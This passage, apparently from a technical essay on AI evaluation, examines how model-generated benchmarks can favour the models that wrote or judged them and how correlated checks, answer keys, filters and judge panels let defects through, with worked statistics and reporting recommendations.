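|---|---|---|
| Checked by model A | 50% | 70% |
| Checked by model B | 65% | 60% |

Model A catches a smaller share of the defects in its own items than in B's. B catches slightly more of the defects in A's items than in its own, so A's defects are not harder to find. On average, the models catch 55% of the defects in their own items and 67.5% of those in the other's, so self-checking lowers the catch rate by 12.5 percentage points. The developer should compare false rejection rates in the same way, in case one model flags more items whether or not they are defective.

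To test whether style is responsible, the developer could have someone reword the items without fixing their defects, then run the checks again. If model A then caught more of the defects in its own items, it had probably been responding to its own style. If its catch rate stayed the same, a blind spot would be more likely, and the developer would need a checker that doesn't share it. In a similar test by Chen and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8B's excess preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 when another model rewrote both sides' answers in one style.

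## Does a benchmark favour the model that wrote it?

Even if that experiment showed that each model judges its own items as strictly as it judges others' items, the finished benchmark could still favour the model that wrote it, because an advantage can build up across hundreds of items without any one of them being defective.

A benchmark can favour the model that wrote it in three ways. First, the model may write in a style that it understands better than its rivals do. In BenchAgents, for example, GPT-4o wrote the calendar prompts and also took the test, so it may have been the model most likely to read a vague prompt as intended. Second, the benchmark may leave out questions the model would fail, either because the model writes only questions it can solve or because a filter keeps only those. Third, if the model also scores the answers, self-preference can raise its own marks.

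### Three benchmarks, three winners

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured the effect in machine translation, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Their main experiment covered translation into English from Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish, languages with relatively little text for models to learn from. Each model wrote 200 texts per language, following instructions that varied the topic, length and style. All three models translated every text, and the author of each set scored the translations from 1 to 6. Xu and colleagues then converted the scores into ranks, with 1 as the best, and calculated

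self-bias = a model's rank on its own benchmark − its average rank on the others' benchmarks

A negative figure means that the model did better on its own benchmark. These are the average ranks over the four languages:

| Model | Gemini's benchmark | GPT's benchmark | Claude's benchmark | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
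| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

For Claude, the calculation is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550. Each model came first on its own benchmark, and Claude came last on both of the others. (The ranks average less than 2, presumably because tied translations shared the better rank.)

The researchers tested the effects of writing the texts and scoring the translations separately. They used MetricX-QE, an independent program that rates translations, to score the translations of the model-written texts. They also had the three models score translations of human-written texts.

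| Model | Writes the texts only | Scores only | Writes and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.124 | −0.302 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.239 | −0.443 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.093 | −0.303 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because all three models showed significantly more bias when they did both jobs than when they only wrote. But Gemini and GPT showed more bias when they only scored than when they did both. The human-written texts were different, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but only Claude's figures look like compounding. Giving the scoring to an independent program removed more than four-fifths of Claude's bias, about half of Gemini's and less than a fifth of GPT's.

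Changing the judge also affected the results in *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants anticipate what a user needs. GPT-5.4 helped create the dialogues and judged the replies. With GPT-5.4 as judge, GPT-5.5 led the next model by 25.5 percentage points in the hardest category. On a sample of 50 dialogues, its lead was 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge and 5.0 points with Kimi K2.6.

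The formula used for the translation results treats the other models' rankings as the truth, which can exaggerate the bias. For example, three equally good models might each write a benchmark that ranks its author first and splits the other two places evenly. Each model then ranks 1 on its own benchmark and averages 2.5 on the others, for a self-bias of −1.5. Its fair rank is 2, so only one place of that comes from favouring itself, and the other half place comes from its rivals favouring themselves. The evidence that some bias exists is stronger than the evidence about its size, because three benchmarks that each rank a different model first can't all be right about which model translates best.

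### Repetitive texts

Xu and colleagues suspect that a model writing in a language it knows poorly falls back on a narrow set of phrases, which it then translates better than other models do. They compared texts by their overlapping character sequences and found that each model's texts on different topics resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts. Some texts were extremely repetitive. One of Gemini's Aymara texts about mobile phones repeated "lurawinak" dozens of times, and Gemini translated the whole run as "various other activities".

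By the researchers' measure, 22.3% of Gemini's texts got stuck repeating themselves. When the models translated its repetitive Bemba texts, the repetition remained in 81% of Gemini's translations, 87% of GPT's and 95% of Claude's. This helps to explain Gemini's advantage on its own texts, but it can't explain the overall pattern. Claude had the largest self-bias when it both wrote and scored, although its texts never got stuck, and GPT had the largest self-bias from writing alone, with only 5.8% of its texts affected.

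As a remedy, the researchers picked the 50 texts from each set of 200 that had the least in common with the model's other texts. For Aymara and Bemba, the table compares them with 50 texts picked at random.

| Task and texts | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only, random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Writes only, most diverse | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
| Writes and scores, random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
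| Writes and scores, most diverse | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

More diverse texts reduced the bias that came from a model writing the benchmark, but when the same model also scored the answers, only Gemini's bias fell noticeably. The statistically significant improvements that Xu and colleagues report come from comparing the most diverse texts with the most repetitive ones, and no developer would deliberately choose the most repetitive texts.

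The bias was much smaller when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, staying within 0.15 of zero. Gemini showed no bias on Kurdish texts, perhaps because more written Kurdish is available. In a separate test with chatbot prompts, Gemini and Claude had almost no self-bias in English or Korean. GPT's self-bias was −0.205 in English, −0.208 in Korean and −0.218 in Bemba, so poor command of a language can't explain it.

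Bias is also hard to see when every model does well. When Gemini wrote Chinese texts and scored English translations of them, it gave its own translations an average of 6.000 out of 6 and those by other models an average of 5.998.

### Answer keys that repeat the author's mistakes

Even when a question has a fixed answer and doesn't need a judge, the model that wrote it can gain an advantage by supplying the answer key. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write maths and language-understanding questions with BenchMaker. Because some benchmarks are harder than others, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group. A model that scores 77% when the group averages 70% gets 1.10. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own benchmark minus the ratio on a human-written one. It averaged 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding.

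The researchers then tried to measure three possible sources separately:

| Source | How they measured it | Maths | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | The model reworded human questions and kept the human keys | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | OpenAI's o3-mini reworded the model's questions and supplied the keys | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Answer key | The model supplied the keys for human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

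The sources add up to more than the total, so they must overlap, but the answer key was clearly the largest. If the model that wrote the benchmark makes the same mistake in the key and when taking the test, it gets a mark for a wrong answer, while every model that answers correctly loses one.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that models on average agree with their own keys at least as often as with one another's. If *p*ᵢ(*y*) is the probability that model *i* gives answer *y*, then

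chance of matching its own key = Σ *p*ᵢ(*y*)²

chance of matching model *j*'s key = Σ *p*ᵢ(*y*) *p*ⱼ(*y*)

Suppose model A answers "12" 90% of the time and "15" otherwise, while model B answers "12" 20% of the time and "15" otherwise. A matches an answer key it wrote 82% of the time and B matches its own 68% of the time, but each matches the other's key only 26% of the time. These rates don't depend on which answer is correct, so each model has an advantage on its own key whichever model is right.

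The human-written benchmarks are an imperfect baseline because some of the models had probably seen them in training. A contamination test flagged two of the seven models in maths and four in language understanding. Prior exposure raises a model's score on the human benchmark, which makes its self-bias look smaller, so the averages may be too low.

To reduce the bias, the Silencer system has models pool their topics, reword one another's questions and reconsider their answer keys after seeing other models' answers. In a larger comparison on maths, these three steps together lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Mixing items from several models lowered it to 0.022, and giving less weight to benchmarks that disagreed with the mixture lowered it to 0.014. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written maths benchmarks rose from 0.79 to 0.94.

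Most of the improvement therefore came from having each model write only part of the test. Wrong answer keys were the main source of bias, but having the models reconsider the keys did little. Across the seven models, it raised the share of correct keys only from 87.7% to 89.2%, as judged by o3-mini.

### Keeping only what the author can solve

Asking a model for an answer along with a question can lead it to write easier questions. In the main translation experiment, the models wrote a reference translation with each text. When Xu and colleagues asked for the text alone, the translations became worse, most of all for Gemini, whose error score on Bemba rose from 2.73 to 8.49. All three models still favoured themselves, so asking for reference translations wasn't the main cause of their bias.

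A filter can make the selection much stronger. Suppose models A and B each solve 70% of 1,000 sound items, independently of each other. A developer keeps only the 700 items that A solves. A now scores 100%, while B solves 490 of the 700 and still scores 70%. The two models are equally good, and checking the items one by one would find nothing wrong.

In practice the gap is usually smaller, because models tend to solve the same items. If B solved 600 of the 700, it would score 86%. A model from A's own family would probably gain more from this overlap than a model from another company would.

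A may also fail some of the kept items on a second attempt. Suppose it always solves 600 of the original items, solves another 200 half the time and never solves the rest. The filter keeps about 700 items, but A would solve only about 650 of them (93%) the second time.

The same problem affects filters that make the generator answer its own question again and discard the item if the new answer doesn't match the key. This is a reasonable way to find unreliable keys. Suppose 900 of 1,000 keys are right, and the generator reproduces 800 of these and 60 of the 100 wrong ones. The share of wrong keys falls from 10% to 7%. But the generator would score 100% on the remaining 860 items if it repeated its answers, while a model that answered every question correctly would score only 93%.

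A benchmark is less likely to favour the model that wrote it if the answer key comes from another source, as in the BenchAgents calendar set, where code chooses a candidate answer. Merlin-Bench shows the model the solution when checking feasibility, which also helps because the benchmark can then keep items that the model couldn't solve alone.

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) is a real example of selection by solvability. A model pursues a goal with online software tools, and the system turns a successful run into a task. It discards the task if that run doesn't produce all the required effects, so every remaining task has already been completed by some model. Several model families contributed tasks, and 24 models took the test.

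On average, models did only 0.5 percentage points better on tasks from their own family, but some gaps were far larger. GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest, and GPT-5.4 mini had a gap of 28.2 points. GLM-5.1's failures on its own family's tasks may be partly due to the requirement that a model succeed in all three attempts.

The scoring may also have favoured the models that wrote the tasks. The test replays the tools' recorded responses so that every model faces the same conditions. A request with no counterpart in the original run returns an error, so a model that works in the same way as the task's author is less likely to get errors. When Kamiński and colleagues scored each model without the tasks written by its own family, GLM-5.1 fell from second place to third, but the ranking otherwise hardly changed.

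### Other subjects

Translation from Bemba might be an unusually bad case. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested for the effect more widely by giving each model's items to a range of models to answer. In most of their nine test sets, six models wrote items and ten answered them. The sets covered computer science, maths, medicine and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people think), and nearly 15,000 items remained after filtering. The researchers describe models' advantage on their own family's items as "typically modest".

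Zheng and colleagues give detailed figures for computer science in English, which had eight authors and twelve answerers. The first column of figures in the table is a family's accuracy on its own items minus its accuracy on other families' items. They point out that this gap also depends on difficulty, because a family that writes hard items will seem to do badly on them. The next column gives the corresponding gap for the whole panel, calculated from the average scores on each author's items. Subtracting the panel's gap from the family's gives a rough correction for difficulty.

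| Family | Its own gap | Whole panel's gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

All figures are in percentage points, with small rounding differences. After the correction, seven of the eight families are within about a point of zero. Qwen appeared to do badly on its own items only because they were hard for all the models. Claude still did worse on its own items after the correction, though this result comes from a single model and 243 items.

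The effects may be small because the benchmark's quality check removes items with suspect answer keys, which were the main source of bias in Silencer's experiments, and because fixed rules rather than a model judge score about 78% of the answers.

In *SemVerBench*, Chen and Liu (2026) asked Claude, GPT and Gemini for difficult questions about whether a software version meets a stated requirement. They discarded the models' answers and used two independent programs to work out the correct ones, so the model that wrote a question had no influence over its answer key. No model did significantly better on its own family's questions, and Gemini did 14 points worse. But each family wrote only 60 questions, so the test could easily miss a moderate advantage. Even GPT-4.1's ten-point advantage on its own family's questions wasn't statistically significant.

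Two medical benchmarks also showed little sign of bias. In *MentalBench* (2026), which tests psychiatric diagnosis, three models answered questions generated by all three, and each model's accuracy on its own questions was within about a point of its average on the others'. In *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), GPT 5.3 rewrote patient records that Kimi 2.5 had written. Every model then scored lower at retrieving information from the records, and GPT 5.3's score fell the most.

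Low-resource translation therefore seems to exaggerate the effect, but large effects can occur elsewhere. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models as judges of conversations about machine learning, biomedicine and finance. Each item pairs a sound conversation with one that contains a planted flaw, and the judge must choose the better conversation, find the faulty turn and name the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 wrote the published items. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a new set from the same kind of source documents and instructions, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh, while Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third.

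The answer key depends on the flaw that the author model meant to plant, and a model may recognise its own idea of a "disorganised" reply more easily than another model's. The size of the shift is uncertain because the new ranking used only 107 pairs, which people hadn't reviewed, compared with 652 in the published ranking. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.979), so either set could have been used to compare them, as long as the developer ignored the author model's own score.

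## How should checks be combined, and how many bad items get through?

Every check misses some defective items, so some will remain in the benchmark. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 items, of which 100 are defective. A check that catches 70% of the defective items and wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 sound ones removes 70 defective items and 45 sound ones. Of the 885 items left, 30 are defective, so the defect rate falls from 10% to 3.4%.

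The developer then runs a second check with the same two rates. If its mistakes are independent of the first check's, it catches 70% of the remaining defects and leaves nine, a defect rate of 1.1%. If it misses the same 30 defects, it catches none of them but rejects about 43 more sound items, so the defect rate rises to 3.6%.

Real pairs of checks fall in between. The table applies Gorbett and colleagues' formula for shared errors, using their average correlation across model families (0.26) and the rough correlation between DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on defective maths questions (0.55). It assumes the two checks never wrongly reject the same sound item.

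| Second check | Defective items kept | Sound items kept | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |
| Independent mistakes | 9 | 812 | 1.1% |
| Correlation of 0.26 | 14 | 812 | 1.7% |
| Correlation of 0.55 | 21 | 812 | 2.5% |
| Misses the same items | 30 | 812 | 3.6% |

Running more checks doesn't make up for a lack of independence between them. If ten checks all missed the same 30 defective items and each independently rejected 5% of the sound ones, 30 of the 569 remaining items (5.3%) would be defective, a far higher share than two independent checks would leave.

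### Estimating the true defect rate

In practice, the developer doesn't know that 100 items are defective, only that the check rejected 115 of 1,000. That 11.5% includes 45 sound items and leaves out 30 defective ones. If the developer has measured the check's error rates on labelled items, the true share of defective items, *d*, follows from

share rejected = catch rate × *d* + false rejection rate × (1 − *d*)

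which rearranges to

*d* = (share rejected − false rejection rate) / (catch rate − false rejection rate)

Here that gives (0.115 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.10, the correct answer. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges.

When defects are rare, the correction depends heavily on the false rejection rate. If the developer had measured that rate on 100 sound items and seen five rejections, the 95% interval for the rate would run from about 2% to 11%. Across that interval, the estimate of *d* would fall from 14% to less than 1%. For one dataset in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of a judge's error rates was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

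A similar problem arises when a check rejects defective items only slightly more often than sound ones. The denominator is then small, which makes the result unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. The correction is also useless if the check rejects nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which a judge flagged no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula gives zero or a negative number for that batch, whatever the judge's usual catch rate.

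The correction also assumes that error rates are the same across the whole set, but a catch rate measured on calendar items may not hold for writing items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own use of the formula.

### Sampling the accepted items

People can estimate how many bad items got through more directly by reviewing a random sample of the accepted items. If they find no defects in *n* items, the 95% upper limit on the defect rate is roughly 3/*n*. A clean sample of 100 therefore gives a limit of about 3%, and one of 300 gives about 1%.

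A sample of 100 from the 885 items would miss all 30 defects only about 3% of the time, so finding no defects in the sample would be good evidence that fewer than 30 remained. With nine defects among 821 items, a sample of 100 would contain none of them nearly a third of the time, but the developer could still claim only that the defect rate was below 3%.

The limit covers only defects the reviewers recognise. If they notice 80% of defects, finding none in a sample of 100 supports a limit of nearly 4%. Reviewers may also defer to the check if they can see its verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports this weakness in its labelling form, which displayed the judge's verdict. Mixing unmarked rejected items into the sample hides the verdict and also provides data on false rejections.

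### Different evidence

Code is the best check to combine with a model-based one when a property is formal, because a program that compares two numbers doesn't interpret text the way a model does. But code misses defects in anything the program doesn't represent. *EngTrace* (2025) planted 60 conceptual defects in worked engineering solutions, each misstating a rule or formula without changing any digits. Its deterministic checks flagged none of them, and four model judges labelled at most about a third as errors.

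In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) combined several kinds of evidence to audit BIRD and Spider, two benchmarks in which models turn questions into database queries. Each item has a reference query as its answer key. In one faulty item, the model must find the accounts of certain clients, but the reference query returns only one of the several accounts that qualify.

SALUS has four models write their own queries and runs them on the database. Then 44 rules vote on whether the reference query is correct. Some rules compare the results, some compare the structure of the queries, and others look for mismatches with the question, such as a "how many" question whose query doesn't count anything. A statistical model uses the pattern of agreement to estimate how reliable each rule is, without human labels. The system then learns which of the four models to trust on which kinds of query.

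The table shows results on 200 randomly chosen BIRD tasks, with counts worked out from the published precision and recall.

| Method | Faulty tasks caught (of 68) | Sound tasks rejected (of 132) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 51 | 15 |
| Majority of the four models | 60 | 25 |
| SALUS | 62 | 15 |
| SALUS, with these tasks kept out of its training | 60 | 18 |

SALUS caught about as many faults as a majority vote but rejected fewer sound tasks. Part of that advantage came from training SALUS on the tasks it was judging, though the training used its own guesses and no human labels.

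Using different kinds of evidence probably matters more than how that evidence is weighted. Votes from rules of the same kind had an average correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.08 for rules of different kinds. On a larger set of 298 tasks, removing either the result comparisons or the structural comparisons lowered F1 by less than 0.05, but removing both lowered it from 0.92 to 0.65.

More sources don't always help. Adding an older auditing system as a fifth source lowered F1 from 0.919 to 0.910. SALUS also caught only four of seven faults caused by inconsistent data, because all four models queried the same flawed database.

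SALUS flagged 42.8% of BIRD's 1,534 development tasks. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using a catch rate of 91% and a false rejection rate of 11%, gives an estimate of about 39% for the true share of faulty tasks, with a 95% interval of 33% to 45%. The correction is fairly small because faults are common in BIRD, so missed faults (about 3.5% of tasks) offset roughly half of the false alarms (about 6.7%).

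### Panels of models

Developers often try to gain independence by adding judges from other companies. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

where *k* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. With that correlation, no panel could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, however many judges it had.

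When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes. Weighting the judges by accuracy hardly helped, perhaps because it used the same nine opinions, whereas SALUS added other evidence. Some of the "errors" were on sentences that people also disagreed about, but even where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

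Newer models don't seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Combining six frontier models with five small open ones doubled the effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was less accurate than the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok (91.5% compared with 93.3%), so a judge can be independent and still too inaccurate to be worth adding.

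Using a second judge from a different model family does help on some tasks. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to label shopping data, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. Since the benefit varies so much, it makes sense to choose a second judge mainly by its accuracy and by how many labelled defects both judges miss, and to give less weight to which company made it.

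### Disagreement as a warning sign

Disagreement between models is a useful reason to recheck an item, even though agreement may be weak evidence that the item is sound. When at least one of Kohli's nine judges dissented, the majority was right only 63% of the time, compared with 91% when the vote was unanimous.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable each piece of one model's answer was according to a second model. They scored this disagreement signal by how often it was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, it scored 0.73, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. Asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct scored only about 0.52 in a similar comparison.

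The signal fails when both models lack the same knowledge. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on trivia questions, it scored 0.42, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. These were small models answering questions, so the method is more obviously suited to checking answer keys than to checking whether a prompt is clear.

### Author, critic and judge

Another approach assigns writing, criticising and judging an item to separate roles. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, did this for English questions for US grades 1 to 12. An "architect" drafts each question, an "adversary" criticises and corrects the draft, and a commercial model-based evaluator gives the final score.

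The adversary is the same model as the architect and works in the same conversation, with the draft still in view, while the evaluator is a different model. The adversary's instructions are specific (for example, it has to try every listed answer in the blank), but it can easily miss the same errors the architect missed.

In the final run, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 9,074 questions and the evaluator passed 97.8% of them. Chen and colleagues then had three models from other companies rescore 390 items without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. After adjusting for how rarely items fail in production, agreement with the evaluator was weak, with a kappa of about 0.13. The judges differed most on fill-in-the-blank questions:

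| Judge | Multiple-choice accepted | Fill-in-the-blank accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial evaluator | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 99% |

When Gemini and GPT-5.1 rejected a fill-in-the-blank question that the evaluator had passed, they most often objected that the answer key left out acceptable answers. No human experts resolved these disagreements, so the true defect rate is unknown. The 97.8% is a pass rate, which can be high even for poor items if the judge is lenient. The system also feeds the evaluator's past criticisms back into the writing prompts, so some of the improvement may come from tailoring questions to this evaluator.

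### Planted defects

A developer can measure a check's catch rate by planting known defects in sound items instead of searching for naturally occurring ones. This applies the idea behind mutation testing to items instead of validators. Planted defects also show whether two checks are independent. If each check misses 30 of 100 planted defects and the checks are independent, about nine defects should get past both. If the number is closer to 30, the second check adds little.

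A catch rate measured with planted defects depends on which defects the developer plants. In *VeriLoop* (2026), a system for auditing AI-run research, every model auditor caught all five planted defects, a catch rate of 100%. But one auditor, Claude Sonnet, missed a natural error in a denominator in all six attempts. The conceptual defects in *EngTrace* were much harder to catch, so planted defects aren't always too easy.

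Planting a defect can also create others by accident. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) altered a trade record to break one rule, but the change also broke another. The original scoring penalised auditors that correctly reported the extra violation. The prompts also stated that exactly one record or step was faulty, which nobody auditing real items would know.

*EngTrace* has a good safeguard against judges that flag everything. It showed each judge the altered step and the original separately, and counted a defect as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step but not the original.

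### Human review of disputed items

If two independent checks each examined all 1,000 items, their verdicts would divide the items like this:

| Verdicts | Defective | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Both reject | 49 | 2 |
| They disagree | 42 | 86 |
| Both accept | 9 | 812 |

Human review of the 128 disputed items is worthwhile because it could rescue 86 sound items that a strict filter would discard. It would not catch the nine defective items that both checks accepted. If the checks missed exactly the same defects, the disputed group would contain no defective items, and 30 defective items would pass without review. A developer therefore still needs to review a random sample of the items that both checks accepted.

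Experts need a process for settling disagreements too. Two doctoral students labelled the tasks used to test SALUS and agreed on 86% of them, and two professors decided the rest. A less targeted review can miss many faults. BIRD's team released a corrected version in November 2025 after an expert review, but it still contained 47 of the 68 faults that Zhou and colleagues had found in their random sample.

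### Repairing items

A developer can have a model rewrite a rejected item instead of discarding it, but the rewrite can introduce new defects. Balepur and colleagues asked three models to revise questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and gave them the writing flaws BenchMarker had detected. Before revision, 97% of the questions had at least two flaws.

| Model | At least two flaws after revision | No flaws after revision | Gained a new flaw |
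|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 64% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen-235B | 68% | 26% | 62% |

BenchMarker also checked the revised questions, so some of the new flaws may be false alarms. If each of its 19 rules independently flagged 5% of flawless questions, 62% of those questions would receive at least one flag. The true rate of new flaws could therefore be well below the figures in the table.

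Other revisions have had clearer side effects. MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder by adding wrong options written by language models. In one question about the change in an atomic number, the correct answer is "zero" and a supposedly wrong option is "does not change". BenchMarker's estimate of how often a supposedly wrong option was actually correct rose from 10% for MMLU to 22% for MMLU-Pro.

A repair can also change what a question tests. In a pilot by Firoozi and colleagues (2025), which Moore and Diana review, GPT-4o helped revise 20 economics questions. Experts considered 17 of the revised questions flawless, but only 14 kept the intended content.

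SALUS is more cautious and proposes a new reference query only when at least three of its models agree. It produced 75 proposals for 134 faulty queries, and 59 of the proposals gave the same results as a human correction. Those 59 make up 79% of the proposals but cover only 44% of the faulty queries.

Repaired items need stricter checks than new ones because a larger share of them are likely to be defective. Suppose the generator tries to repair the 70 defective items that the check caught, and half of the repairs work. The original check would accept about 33 of the 35 sound repairs and 10 or 11 of the 35 failed ones, so roughly 24% of the accepted repairs would be defective, compared with 3.4% of accepted new items from the same generator. Discarding the bad items and generating more is safer unless items are expensive to produce.

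### What rejection removes

The check rejected 45 of the 900 sound items, and this 5% may not be a random sample. If 100 of the 900 were especially hard and 30 of these 45 rejections fell on them, the benchmark would lose 30% of its hard items and less than 2% of the others. Peng and colleagues' solvability check showed this kind of bias against hard questions.

Filtering can also change which model ranks first. When Balepur and colleagues removed questions with two or more writing flaws from their 12 benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random moved each of them by only one place. The removed questions may have been unfair, but Moore and Diana point out that the remaining ones may also differ in content and difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the best overall judge of writing flaws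 in Balepur and colleagues' study and probably helped choose the questions, which may partly explain its rise.

### What to report

Benchmark authors should report results for each property separately, because a single pass rate can hide that a check works for consistency but fails for clarity. They should give the catch rate and false rejection rate for each property, with the number of labelled items behind each rate. Moore and Diana recommend publishing the full table of right and wrong verdicts for each criterion, with intervals, and having experts review some unflagged items to estimate what the check missed. Benchmark authors should also report results on planted and natural defects separately.

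Benchmark papers should also state which model and version did each job (writing the items, supplying the answer keys, criticising the drafts, judging them and grading the answers) and whether any of these jobs were done in the same conversation. Without this information, readers can't tell which models' scores to distrust or whether two checks were likely to make the same mistakes.

Scores need a margin of error for the defects that remain. Zhou and colleagues calculate this margin for the gap between two models' scores. If *e* of *N* items are defective, correcting them would change the gap by an amount with a standard deviation of at most 2√*e*/*N*. For BIRD, with an estimated 564 faulty tasks out of 1,534, they conclude that a lead of less than 5.1 percentage points isn't reliable at the 95% level, so the top system can't be separated from the next 20. With 30 defective items out of 885,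 the same calculation gives 2.0 points. The method assumes that defects affect the models independently and don't systematically favour either one, so it doesn't cover a wrong answer key that repeats its author's mistakes.

Benchmark authors should publish the items they discard, with the check that rejected each one and the reason. For repaired items, Moore and Diana recommend keeping the original and revised versions, and any suggested revisions that the authors turned down. Other researchers could then look for sound items among the rejects and compare the rejected and kept items by difficulty and subject matter.
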